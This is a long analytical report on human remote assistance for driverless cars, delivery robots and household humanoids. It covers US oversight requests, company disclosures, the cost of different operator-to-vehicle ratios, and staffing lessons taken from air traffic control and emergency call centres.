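An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A stop doesn't count if a remote assistant gets the car moving with advice, even if the car waited ten minutes for that advice.

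Waymo counted 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout under the rules of California's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV's new definition would probably have covered only the 63 stops after which people had to retrieve the car. The two state agencies could therefore publish correct numbers that differ by a factor of 25.

### Markey's investigation

Markey sent 14 questions to each of the seven companies on 3 February 2026. Waymo and Aurora replied on 17 February, four others on 3 March and Tesla on 26 March. None disclosed how often its vehicles need help.

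Waymo declined to say how often its cars request help, writing that the frequency was a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the number was "not material" to the performance of its software, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. Tesla skipped the question about frequency, 1(c), and cited trade secrets at the end of its letter.

May Mobility argued that companies don't measure interventions in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". It is right about the problem, since a company that counted every request would look worse than one that counted only changed plans. But that is a reason to agree on a definition, and until then a company could publish its own next to its number. Waymo could similarly answer its own objection by publishing the number of requests its agents answer.

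The replies about delays had the same problem. Markey asked how long a vehicle waits after requesting help before a person begins to deal with the request. Most of the companies that gave figures reported the signal delay instead. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists one-way delays from 100 to 300 milliseconds, but these are not all alike. Motional's signal takes 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction, while Nuro gave a single figure of 200.

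Markey published the replies on 31 March and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency". He asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate and promised a bill with reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Whether frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, as Markey argues, depends on the kind of help. A car that often requests confirmation while it keeps driving needs people less than one that rarely requests help but can't move without an answer. A single intervention rate wouldn't distinguish the two, so the companies would have to report more than the frequency Markey asked about.

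### Five figures that would allow a comparison

Five figures for the same period would be enough to compare how two companies staff the same kind of remote work. The table shows these figures for one week at two hypothetical companies, each with 100 robots in service and five operators at their desks around the clock.

| Figure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-hours in service | 16,800 | 16,800 |
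| Operator-hours at the desk | 840 | 840 |
| Requests answered | 16,800 | 22,680 |
| Average handling time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Requests waiting over 5 minutes | 0.5% | 22% |

The first two figures give the ratio, and the others show what lies behind it:

robots per operator = robot-hours / operator-hours = 16,800 / 840 = 20

utilisation = requests answered × handling time / operator-hours

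Both companies have 20 robots per operator, but Company A's operators are busy 67% of the time and Company B's 90%, because B's robots need help 35% more often. By the Erlang C formula, a robot at Company B is more than 40 times as likely to wait over five minutes for help.

For the ratios to be comparable, every company would have to use the same definitions. "In service" could mean that a robot is on a trip or available for one, which would exclude robots that are charging or under repair. Operator-hours would exclude breaks and supervisors' time, and companies would report remote assistance, remote driving and continuous monitoring separately. They would also have to either report operators who answer passengers or emergency services separately or count those calls as requests.

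These figures would not show whether the operators' answers were correct. Waymo checks samples of its agents' work, so it could in principle publish an error rate. But companies would have to agree on what counts as an error before their rates could be compared, and a company that checked only easy requests would look better than one that checked difficult ones.

Most companies probably have the data already. Waymo logs every interaction, May Mobility keeps a database of them, and Motional and Zoox track some of the data. Company-wide totals for three months would reveal less to competitors than figures by city and hour, but they would still show how busy the operators are, which some companies may want to keep secret.

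### Who is working towards a standard?

No regulator appears to require all five figures yet, but some of the terms have common definitions. California's new rules define "remote assistant" and "remote driver" in line with an engineering standard, SAE J3016. Companies also have to tell the DMV who their remote assistants are, so the DMV could count how many each company employs, but not how many are on duty at once.

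Companies applying to deploy driverless cars in California do not have to include requests for help in the operational data they submit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists test miles, collisions, braking events and immobilisations. The Public Utilities Commission collects more detail about stoppages, and CPUC (2024) announced that companies would have to report them trip by trip.

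Local agencies have asked for more data. SFCTA (2025) asked the DMV to require companies to report mileage by area, type of road and time of day, because the rate of stoppages or collisions depends on where and when the cars drive. Without this breakdown, a company that works mostly on quiet suburban streets could seem to need less help than one in a crowded city centre. SFMTA, which runs San Francisco's public transport, asked for regular data on whether companies answer emergency services within the required 30 seconds. That would provide a public measure of waiting time, but only for telephone calls.

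A California bill, SB 1246, came closer to measuring the workload itself. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would require companies to keep data on the staffing and assignments of remote assistants and remote drivers, and on response times to emergencies and immobilisations. California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a May estimate of the bill's costs, also mentions summary statistics that would have to be posted. Staffing and response times would cover part of the list of five, but a comparison would still need the number of ordinary requests and the time operators spend on them.

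Federal proposals are further from this. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. According to congress.wiki, a site that tracks bills, the reports would be monthly and NHTSA would publish them in machine-readable form, but the site lists no progress since the bill's introduction. The Trump administration is also developing safety requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), but these concern how the vehicles behave on the road.

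## How much money does a higher ratio save?

If an operator costs $30 an hour, raising the ratio from 3 to 20 robotaxis per operator saves about 71 cents for every mile that passengers pay for. Raising it to 40 saves only another 6 cents, and may cost more than that if the cars wait longer for help. The cheapest ratio depends on the cost of waiting as well as on wages, so it differs between companies.

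### Operator cost per mile

The formula divides what an operator costs by the paid miles that the operator's vehicles drive:

operator cost per mile = hourly cost of an operator / (vehicles per operator × paid miles per vehicle-hour)

The table assumes a labor cost of $30 an hour, including payroll taxes and paid breaks, and 12 paid miles for each hour a car is in service, excluding miles driven empty. The last column compares the cost with a fare of $2 a mile, slightly less than the average for American ride-hailing in Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026).

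| Vehicles per operator | Operator cost per paid mile | Share of a $2 fare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | 125% |
| 3 | 83 cents | 42% |
| 6 | 42 cents | 21% |
| 10 | 25 cents | 13% |
| 20 | 12.5 cents | 6% |
| 40 | 6.3 cents | 3% |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the ratio, because little operator cost remains after them. At 20 vehicles per operator, eliminating that cost entirely would save only another 12.5 cents a mile.

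Saving a few cents a mile still adds up in a large fleet. With 3,000 cars in service around the clock, going from 20 to 40 vehicles per operator would save about $20 million a year, and going from 3 to 20 would save about $223 million.

The formula works only if the ratio and the mileage count the same vehicles. Waymo's ratio of 43 includes parked cars, which drive no paid miles. Combining it with 12 paid miles an hour gives less than 6 cents per paid mile, which is too low. At $30 an hour, Waymo's 70 agents would cost about $353,000 a week. If passengers are on board for 53% of its 4 million weekly miles, the cost is about 17 cents per paid mile, or 88 cents per trip.

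### The cost of waiting

A robotaxi that drives 12 paid miles an hour at $2 a mile earns 40 cents a minute, so the company loses roughly that much for each minute the car stands still when somebody wants a ride. A stranded passenger may also want a refund or choose another company next time.

Other people bear some of the costs. If the car holds up a bus carrying 40 people whose time is worth $15 an hour each, the delay costs them $10 a minute in total.

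The next table applies two waiting costs to the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots. The lower cost, 40 cents a minute, covers only lost fares. The higher cost, $5 a minute, is an assumed average that includes delays to other people. Staff cost $30 an hour each, and the waits come from the Erlang C formula.

| Operators | Robots per operator | Staff cost per hour | Robot-minutes spent waiting per hour | Total at 40 cents a minute | Total at $5 a minute |
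|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | $120 | 197 | $199 | $1,107 |
| 5 | 20 | $150 | 39 | $166 | $346 |
| 6 | 17 | $180 | 11 | $184 | $236 |
| 7 | 14 | $210 | 3 | $211 | $227 |
| 8 | 12.5 | $240 | 1 | $240 | $245 |

Each extra operator costs $30 an hour but reduces waiting by less than the one before. If waiting costs 40 cents a minute, the fifth operator cuts the cost of waiting by $63 an hour and the sixth by only $11, so five operators is the cheapest number. If waiting costs $5 a minute, seven is cheapest.

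A company that considers only its own losses will therefore choose a higher ratio than is best for the city. A fine for long waits could narrow the gap. With five operators, about 12 requests a day wait more than five minutes, and a sixth operator would reduce that to fewer than one. A fine of about $40 for each of those waits would make the sixth operator worth paying for.

Losing permission to operate would cost far more. The 100 cars could take in up to $57,600 a day, enough to pay a sixth operator for 80 days.

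The cheapest ratio also depends on the size of the fleet. With 3,000 of the same robots, it would be about 28 robots per operator at 40 cents a minute and 26 at $5, because a large pool of operators can keep waits short with little spare staff. This calculation leaves out surges and the mistakes people may make when they are busy more than 85% of the time. Both are reasons to choose a lower ratio.

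Trucking companies have less to gain from a high ratio. At 20 trucks per operator, a truck that covers 50 paid miles an hour would have an operator cost of 3 cents a mile. Doubling the ratio would save 1.5 cents a mile.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast

Goldman Sachs estimates that one person supervises six vehicles today and will supervise 26 in 2035. It expects the change to help bring the cost of running an American robotaxi below $1 a mile. With the wage and mileage used above, the operator's cost would fall from 42 cents a mile to just under 10. That saving of 32 cents is larger than the 21 cents the bank expects from lower vehicle depreciation.

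The saving depends on the starting point of six vehicles per operator, which looks low. *Analyzing the impact of AI on profit pools* (Chang, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the forecast, also cites Waymo's staffing figures and Pony.ai's statement that it has reached about 30 vehicles per assistant in some locations. A company with 20 vehicles per operator would save only 3 cents a mile by reaching 26, and Pony.ai may already have passed 26 in some places.

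Chang and colleagues write that ratios are typically low when a service is new and reach double digits once the company has proven its software in the area. If the estimate of six counts only operators on duty, it may therefore be an average of new and established services.

The bank's estimates have also changed quickly. In 2025, Goldman Sachs put the ratio at three and predicted it would reach 10 in 2030 and 35 in 2040. About three quarters of the saving in that forecast would have come by 2030, according to the formula.

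### Profit per car in China

In November 2025, Pony.ai announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Guangzhou, meaning each car's fares covered the cost of owning and running it. According to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), each car made 23 trips and brought in 299 yuan (about $42) a day after discounts and refunds, or 13 yuan a trip. The costs included depreciation over six years, charging, remote assistance, ground staff, maintenance, insurance, parking and network fees.

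An analyst asked what remote assistance ratio the cost calculation assumed. Leo Wang gave only the year-end target of 30 vehicles per assistant, so it is unclear whether the calculation used 30 or the 20 already reached.

Raising the ratio from 20 to 30 cars per assistant probably saves little. If an assistant costs 40 yuan an hour and a car is in service 20 hours a day, remote assistance would cost 40 yuan per car per day at 20 cars per assistant and 27 yuan at 30. The saving is about what one trip earns. At three cars per assistant, roughly the limit that Chinese regulators used to impose, remote assistance would cost 267 yuan per car per day, almost all of the car's revenue.

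Breaking even on each car does not make the company profitable. *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025) reports a net loss of $61.6 million for the third quarter of 2025, and its Guangzhou figures are averages over two weeks. Huxiu reports that Shenzhen later broke even too, but that the calculation excludes the costs of head-office research, launching in new cities and expanding abroad.

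Pony.ai's operating loss was still $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. Under the assumptions above, raising the ratio from 20 to 40 for all 2,768 cars would save about $700,000 a quarter, or 1% of that loss.

Cheaper insurance might save more than a higher ratio. Pony.ai's premium per car fell 19% when it renewed its policies, according to its filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. A similar cut to the 50 cents a mile that Goldman Sachs estimated for insurance in 2025 would save 9.5 cents a mile, compared with about 6 cents from raising the ratio from 20 to 40.

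WeRide also lost money in the third quarter of 2026, although its revenue rose 88%, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Its foreign business, which has higher gross margins, brought in nearly half of that revenue. In countries with higher fares, an operator's wage is a smaller share of each fare, but a stopped car loses more money, so if wages were the same, the cheapest ratio there would have fewer cars per operator.

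### The rest of the staff

Remote operators are only part of a robotaxi company's workforce. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston observed commercial services and interviewed 27 experts. Their models suggested that replacing taxis with robotaxis would remove 57% to 76% of frontline jobs. Labour remained a significant cost, but a car's utilisation and annual mileage had the greatest effect on whether a service could compete.

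In the second study, published in 2026, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston found that automation splits some of a driver's tasks among several jobs, combines others and creates new jobs to support the cars. They did not estimate how many people the industry will employ.

A higher remote ratio doesn't reduce the cost of cleaning, repairs or roadside help. Suppose 100 cars need five remote operators and 15 other people on duty, all paid the same. Doubling the number of cars per operator would cut the wage bill by only an eighth. Keeping the cars busy could help more, because it would spread the cost of the vehicles and all 20 people over more paid miles.

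### Other ways to cut the bill

A company can also hire cheaper staff, reduce the number of requests or handle each one faster. The table compares these options for the hypothetical fleet, assuming that waiting costs 40 cents a minute. Every row except the second uses the cheapest number of operators for that case.

| Change | Operators | Robots per operator | Staff and waiting cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
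| None | 5 | 20 | $166 |
| Remove one operator | 4 | 25 | $199 |
| Halve the requests | 3 | 33 | $99 |
| Halve the handling time | 3 | 33 | $99 |
| Pay $10 an hour instead of $30 | 6 | 17 | $64 |

Removing an operator without changing anything else raises both the ratio and the total cost. The cheapest option has the lowest ratio, because a company that pays low wages can afford more spare staff. Investors who judge a company by its ratio alone could therefore wrongly conclude that a low-cost, well-staffed operation has weak technology.

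Waymo employs about half of its agents in the Philippines. If, for illustration, staffing a desk cost $10 an hour there and $30 in the United States, the average would be $20, and the operator cost per trip would fall from 88 cents to 59. Waymo would have to raise its ratio from 43 to 64 to save as much with American staff alone.

Halving the number of requests and halving the handling time cost the same in the table, but halving the handling time leads to fewer long waits. Only about one request a day would wait more than five minutes, compared with about 13 if the number of requests were halved, because operators would become free sooner. A company worried about blocked roads might therefore prefer faster handling.

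Better passenger features can reduce requests, as better driving software does. Wong reports that Pony.ai added accessibility features for visually impaired passengers, who then needed less help from its staff. The company pays to develop such improvements once and can use them in every car, so the saving grows with the fleet. Hiring cheaper staff saves the same amount on every hour of work.

### Why delivery robots need higher ratios

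Low fees make operator costs much harder for a delivery company to absorb. Chang and colleagues assume that a delivery robot brings in $4 to $5 per trip. Suppose it earns $4.50 and makes one delivery an hour. The formula then uses deliveries instead of miles:

operator cost per delivery = hourly cost of an operator / (robots per operator × deliveries per robot-hour)

At $30 an hour and three robots per operator, each delivery costs $10 in operator time, more than twice the fee. Ten robots per operator, Coco's stated goal, would cut that to $3, and 20 would cut it to $1.50.

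A robotaxi at 20 vehicles per operator also costs $1.50 an hour in operator time, but that is only 6% of the $24 it earns, compared with a third of the delivery robot's $4.50. The delivery company would need about 107 robots per operator to bring its operator cost down to 6% of earnings.

A delivery robot also loses less money while it waits, only 7.5 cents a minute in fees, so its company can tolerate longer waits. In the finite-fleet model, three operators would keep about 87 of 100 robots running, and four would keep about 95. The eight extra robots would earn about $35 an hour, slightly more than the fourth operator costs. A fifth would keep only about one more robot running. The cheapest ratio is therefore 25 robots per operator, compared with 20 for the robotaxi company.

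Even then, operators' wages would take more than a quarter of the revenue. To reduce that share, the company needs robots that need less help, cheaper staff or more deliveries per hour. Removing another operator would cost more in extra waiting than it saved in wages. If late meals led to refunds, waiting would cost more and the cheapest ratio might be lower.

One delivery an hour may be optimistic. Chang and colleagues estimate that 20,000 to 30,000 delivery robots worldwide brought in a couple of hundred million dollars in 2025. If the total was $200 million, each robot brought in an average of about $18 to $27 a day, which equals the fees from four to six deliveries. If each robot made five deliveries in a ten-hour day, the operator cost at 20 robots per operator would be $3 per delivery, though a company with so few orders could probably give each operator more robots.

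## What do air traffic control and emergency dispatch show about staffing limits?

Air traffic control limits how many aircraft one controller handles at a time. American emergency call centres aim to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds and have no such limit per person. For remote operators, a similar limit on robots suits people who watch them continuously, while an answer-time standard suits people who respond to requests.

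### Aircraft per controller

Aviation authorities divide the sky into sectors, and a controller keeps the aircraft in each one safely apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets an alert level for each sector as a number of aircraft. If forecast traffic exceeds that level, staff must check whether the controller will cope, but traffic may still exceed it for a while.

Until 2018, the FAA calculated the level by assuming that each aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's time, as Hanson, Gulding and Afshar explain in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP)*:

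alert level = average minutes in the sector / 0.6

If aircraft take six minutes to cross a sector, the level is 10 aircraft, which is six minutes divided by 36 seconds. This is essentially the fan-out formula, with the crossing time as the whole cycle and the 36 seconds as interaction time. The table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) runs from 5 aircraft for a three-minute crossing to 18 for crossings of 11 minutes or more. The FAA's Vern Payne says the 36 seconds came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. His account is in *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of questions and answers from a workshop held by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

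Hanson and colleagues compared the formula with the levels the Miami control centre actually used. The crossing times come from one week in October 2015.

| Miami sector | Average crossing | Level by formula | Level in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 minutes | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.9 minutes | 16.5 | 14 |
| 19 | 16.0 minutes | 18 | 18 |
| 43 | 24.6 minutes | 18 | 19 |
| 46 | 6.3 minutes | 10.6 | 15 |

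If the levels in use are right, an aircraft needs about 25 seconds of attention in sector 46 and up to 93 seconds in sector 3. Crossing times were fairly uniform in sector 46 but varied widely in sector 3, which suggests that sector 3 has more complicated traffic. Hanson and colleagues did not know the centre's reasons, but they concluded that local staff had corrected the formula from experience. A robotaxi company that used one handling time for every city could repeat the formula's error.

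Sector 43 shows a different limit. The formula would allow 41 aircraft there without the cap of 18. With the actual 19 aircraft, at 36 seconds each, the controller would spend less than half the time on individual aircraft. The cap presumably reflects how many aircraft one person can keep track of, even if each needs little attention.

### When a sector fills up

The FAA tries to act before a controller is overloaded. Its current rule, *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, tells staff to look at least an hour ahead and recommends 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Staff can look this far ahead because they have flight plans.

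Staff may accept a short peak in traffic, add a second controller or split the sector. Centres combine sectors when traffic is light and separate them as it grows. To open a new sector, the first controller briefs the second on the traffic, moves the aircraft to a new radio frequency and hands them over in the computer system. A controller at the ICAO workshop described a split at 29,000 feet that freed the person handling the lower part from check-in calls by aircraft only passing over.

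Splitting a sector works only if another controller is available. Payne said the FAA staffs each shift to cover all the sectors that normally open at the busiest time, with a reserve for breaks, training and other duties.

If that is not enough, the FAA reduces the traffic. It can space aircraft further apart, reroute them, hold them in the air or delay them at their departure airports. An aircraft on the ground can wait safely, while one in the air keeps burning fuel and still needs a controller.

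Air traffic control staff have to log each serious alert, including the sector's staffing and any action they took, and keep the record for 45 days. If the same sector keeps triggering alerts, they have to study the cause and may redesign the sector. A similar log for robotaxis would show whether a company had seen an overload coming and what it did.

### How busy can a controller be?

The FAA replaced the 36-second formula because it ignored differences in workload between sectors and did not cover combined sectors, according to the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018). The new model estimates workload using a year of traffic data.

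Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimates how many aircraft a sector of airspace can handle with a simulation, which Russo describes in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*. The software breaks each flight into tasks, such as answering the first call, searching for conflicts and giving clearance to descend, and adds up the time they take. It then relates this workload to the number of aircraft entering the sector. The sector counts as full when these tasks take up 70% of the controller's time, or 42 minutes an hour. Controllers from the simulated centre check the routes, tasks and results.

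Eurocontrol's 70% threshold is the same percentage that Cummings and Mitchell took from studies of operators, but it does not independently confirm their limit, because Eurocontrol adjusted the threshold and its task model together until they fitted more realistic simulations. The remaining 30% includes time to recover and work that the software can't count, such as general monitoring of the radar screen.

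Other authorities use different thresholds. ICAO's *Workshop Key Takeaways* lists 90% for the FAA and 60% for Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Payne attributed the FAA's high figure to automation, which takes over tasks such as coordinating flight plans and leaves more time for keeping aircraft apart. The authorities probably also count different tasks as work. In the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, where each robot needs two minutes of help an hour, these thresholds would allow 18 robots per operator at 60%, 21 at 70% and 27 at 90%. A company that adopted "the air traffic limit" could therefore choose almost any ratio in that range.

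### Answering within 15 seconds

Emergency call centres can't limit the number of callers, so they plan around how long callers wait. The US National Emergency Number Association's standard requires staff to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and recommends answering 95% within 20 seconds. The time is measured from the call's arrival until the caller and call-taker can talk, and centres should check their results at least monthly, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*.

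Los Angeles used an Erlang calculator to work out how many operators it needs to meet this standard. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026) reports that the city averages 332 emergency calls an hour and needs 100 operators over 24 hours. If each works eight hours, about 33 are on duty at once. By the Erlang C formula, they could meet the standard if calls took up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds each. At that length, they would be busy 78% of the time.

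The city had far fewer. The department compared three dates in 2024 and 2025:

| Date | Operators assigned to 911 that day | Calls | Answered within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2024 | 24 | 8,316 | 45% |
| 4 August 2025 | 34 | 8,152 | 65% |
| 14 August 2024 | 27 | 8,112 | 47% |
| 14 August 2025 | 28 | 8,591 | 44% |
| 31 August 2024 | 25 | 8,734 | 48% |
| 31 August 2025 | 32 | 9,143 | 52% |

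Ten more operators made a large difference on 4 August, but one more operator on 14 August did not make up for a 6% rise in calls.

With only a third of the necessary staff, the Erlang C formula would predict an endless queue. This did not happen partly because operators on the non-emergency line, whom the table leaves out, also take 911 calls. Many callers probably also gave up, which a robotaxi that really is stuck can't do. From January to late October 2025, the city received about 2.39 million 911 calls and answered 2.04 million, leaving 15% unanswered.

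The Los Angeles Police Department opposes reserving some operators for non-emergency calls. Staff on its non-emergency line answer any waiting 911 call first, so the city keeps most of the benefit of pooling its operators. Hiring adds capacity slowly because a new operator takes about a year to qualify.

Atlanta's emergency centre shows how much a nearly full staff can help, but also how a single percentage can obscure long waits. The centre hired 48 people in 2024 and had six vacancies left when it reported answering 82.7% of calls within 15 seconds, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025). Only 84.9% were answered within 20 seconds, so about seven in eight of the callers who waited longer than 15 seconds also waited longer than 20, and the figures don't show how much longer.

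A disaster can overwhelm even a centre that normally meets the standard. If calls in the Los Angeles calculation rose by 40%, as calls in San Francisco did on the day of the blackout, the 33 operators would receive about 9% more work than they could do, and the queue would grow until callers gave up. San Francisco's dispatchers also spent time on hold with Waymo, which made their shortage worse.

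### Air traffic control for driverless cars

Hampshire and colleagues argued in 2020 that the United States should supervise driverless cars somewhat as it supervises aircraft. They suggested that each company could run its own centre, or a national network of local and regional centres could pass cars from one to another as they travelled. Separate company centres would need more staff in total because each would have a smaller pool.

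The staffing estimates assume that a tenth of vehicles are driverless and that each requests help once every 11,000 miles, with each request taking ten minutes to handle. The request rate is the best result in California's 2018 disengagement reports. The hourly mileage for 52 metropolitan areas with more than a million people comes from a 2017 national travel survey. The main model covers the busiest hour and treats a request as lost if no operator is free.

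They also considered requests that arrive in bursts, for example when a fallen tree stops one car after another. In the middle column below, the variance in the number of open requests is twice the usual level, and in the last column it is four times the usual level.

| Metropolitan area | Operators, independent requests | Operators, bursts | Operators, strong bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | 111 | 122 |
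| Phoenix | 43 | 47 | 54 |
| Buffalo | 13 | 14 | 18 |

Strong bursts would require 18% more operators in New York and 38% more in Buffalo. Even these bursts are mild compared with a blackout that affects much of a fleet at once.

The widely quoted result that one operator could replace 14,840 drivers is less reliable than the table. It assumes one operator per 200 million miles driven a year, which is outside both ranges implied by the estimates for individual areas. Those ranges are roughly 410 to 910 million miles per operator if all vehicles count, and 41 to 91 million if only driverless ones do.

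The calculation uses formulas from telephone engineering, despite the comparison with air traffic control. It sets no limit on how many cars an operator supports and has no way to keep cars off the road when operators are busy, so it is much closer to planning for an emergency call centre. Hampshire and colleagues do draw on air traffic control when they discuss the operators. They expect the work to be similarly stressful and call for research that could lead to a licence for remote operators.

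### Are remote agents like aircraft dispatchers?

The comparison with aviation became a political dispute in February 2026. In his letters to robotaxi companies, Markey wrote that remote operators resemble aircraft dispatchers, "a regulated profession". Dispatchers usually work for an airline and are distinct from air traffic controllers. Working remotely, they decide with the captain on a flight's route and altitude and whether it complies with the law.

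Waymo rejected the comparison two weeks later. McNamara wrote in Waymo's reply that dispatchers monitor a flight, its weather and its mechanical condition for the whole journey, whereas Waymo's agents typically spend only seconds on a car.

McNamara is right that the workloads differ. A dispatcher stays responsible for each flight, while an agent's cars rarely need help, so the agent can handle more of them. Dispatcher staffing is therefore a poor guide to robotaxi ratios. But Markey's main point was about regulation. An agent who spends only seconds on a car can still give it a wrong answer, as happened with the school bus in Austin, so short interactions don't justify leaving the agent's qualifications to the company. Waymo described its training and certification in detail but did not explain why a public licence would be unsuitable.

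Other companies are more willing to use the word "dispatch". Aurora, for example, told Markey that its specialists advise driverless trucks "in the same way traditional dispatch does for human drivers today". Trucking dispatchers do a different job from air traffic controllers and emergency dispatchers, which may be why the comparison suited Aurora.

### What robot companies can copy

A fixed limit on vehicles per person makes most sense when the person watches them continuously, as in Eiheiji, where the limit is three carts. This job resembles an air traffic controller's because every vehicle takes some attention even when nothing is wrong. But unlike a driverless cart, which has only its software, an aircraft has pilots who can deal with many problems themselves.

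For remote assistance, a limit on expected work would be more useful than a limit on the number of cars per operator. A company could forecast the minutes of help its cars will need in the next hour and set an alert at, say, 42 minutes per operator. The forecast would have to vary with the city and the weather, as the sector levels do. Stopped robots can often wait safely, so a company could tolerate short peaks in workload that would be dangerous in air traffic control, except when a robotaxi is stopped in a junction.

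Robot companies can also limit demand, which emergency call centres can't. Waymo has reduced its fleet in San Francisco before a storm, much as the FAA holds aircraft on the ground. Zoox withdraws robotaxis once its operators get too busy, but the FAA's practice suggests withdrawing them earlier, when a queue is forecast. Forecasts won't help with a sudden power cut, for which a company needs reserve staff or cars that can park by themselves.

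Answer-time standards transfer well to remote assistance because requests from callers and robots form similar queues. The requests are mostly independent until a shared event brings many at once. To meet both parts of the 911 standard, the hypothetical company with 100 robots would need seven operators, or 14 robots each. A company with 3,000 of the same robots would need 110, or 27 each, so the same standard allows a higher ratio when the pool is large. The standard would be unnecessarily strict for a car parked at the kerb, so a company could apply it only to robots that block traffic or have a passenger in difficulty. Publishing the longest waits as well would prevent the problem with Atlanta's figures.

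Rest should be easier to arrange for remote assistants than for controllers. A controller who takes a break has to hand over a sector full of moving aircraft, while a Waymo agent can log out between requests and the software sends the next request to another agent. Rest rules vary by company. Tesla allows at most five working days in a row and gives two 15-minute breaks and lunch in each shift, while May Mobility's breaks are shorter but more frequent. The FAA's reserve for breaks is also worth copying. If a company needs seven operators at their desks and each spends a sixth of the shift on breaks, it has to schedule at least nine.

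## Why do household and humanoid robots need more operator time?

An operator can often help a robotaxi with a short answer, such as which lane is closed. When a household robot fails to pick up a glass, a person usually has to guide its arms and fingers until it has a firm hold. If a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of this teleoperation, one operator can handle at most five robots, compared with 31 robots per operator in the hypothetical fleet of 100. Operators of some robot arms in warehouses and shops each handle far more robots because the tasks are narrower.

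### Guiding a hand instead of answering a question

A remote driver controls a car's steering and speed, but a humanoid has many more movements to control. 1X's product page for its household humanoid, NEO, lists 22 independent movements for each hand and seven for each arm. Software usually converts the operator's gestures into joint movements, but the operator still has to guide the whole action as it happens.

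In *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023), planning software moved a robot arm through open space and picked objects up. A person took over when objects had to fit together, for example to push a coffee pod into a machine and close the lid. The forces between touching objects are hard to predict, and some steps need more precision than the robot's cameras provide. The newer Assistron system also leaves contact with objects to its user.

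Small errors matter a great deal when a robot handles objects. In simulation, Mandlekar and colleagues added errors of up to 10 millimetres and 10 degrees to the software's estimates of objects' positions and orientations. The planning software then dropped or failed to grasp the object in almost a quarter of attempts, up from none. A robotaxi can misjudge a traffic cone's position by a centimetre without consequence.

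The robot's own hand can also hide the object. When a real arm had to assemble a small frame and hang a tool on it, its wrist camera had no view of the steps the person guided.

Homes also vary, which makes tasks harder for robots. In a simulated version of the tool-hanging task, software trained on camera images succeeded 79% of the time when the objects started in roughly the same places, but only 41% when they could start anywhere in a larger area. A real kitchen varies much more, and people move things around in it every day.

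A household robot may also be unable to pause safely. A car can usually stop and wait, but a robot holding a full glass has to keep gripping it with the right force. 1X reduces this risk by barring its robot from handling heavy, hot or sharp objects, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Signal delay also matters more for household robots, because it affects every correction a person makes while guiding the robot's hand.

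### From 31 robots to five

The fan-out formula shows the combined effect of longer help and shorter runs:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (20 + 5) / 5 = 5 robots

Either change alone would lower the limit less than both together. If the robots in the hypothetical fleet still ran for 60 minutes but needed five minutes of help, one operator could handle 13. If they ran for 20 minutes but still needed only two minutes of help, one operator could handle 11.

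Five robots are also too many if they can't wait long. The next table applies the finite-fleet queueing model, in which a waiting robot can't send another request, to one operator working alone.

| Robots | Operator busy | Mean wait | Robots running by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 1 minute | 1.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 2 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 3.2 |
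| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 3.9 |

Pooling operators helps here too. If ten operators shared 40 robots, the mean wait would be about 25 seconds, compared with four minutes for one operator with four robots. But pooling doesn't shorten the five minutes of help each robot needs.

### NEO's remote operators

1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025. In a Wall Street Journal test at the time, NEO needed a remote operator for every task, according to DroneXL (2025). In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year and that operators would control it at first. In late October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) still described it as working under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

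1X describes the arrangement differently. It says on its page that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that the owner can book a "1X Expert" for any chore the robot hasn't learned. The two accounts are compatible if NEO has learned few chores. The page gives answering the door as an example of an autonomous task and the laundry as an example of a job for an expert.

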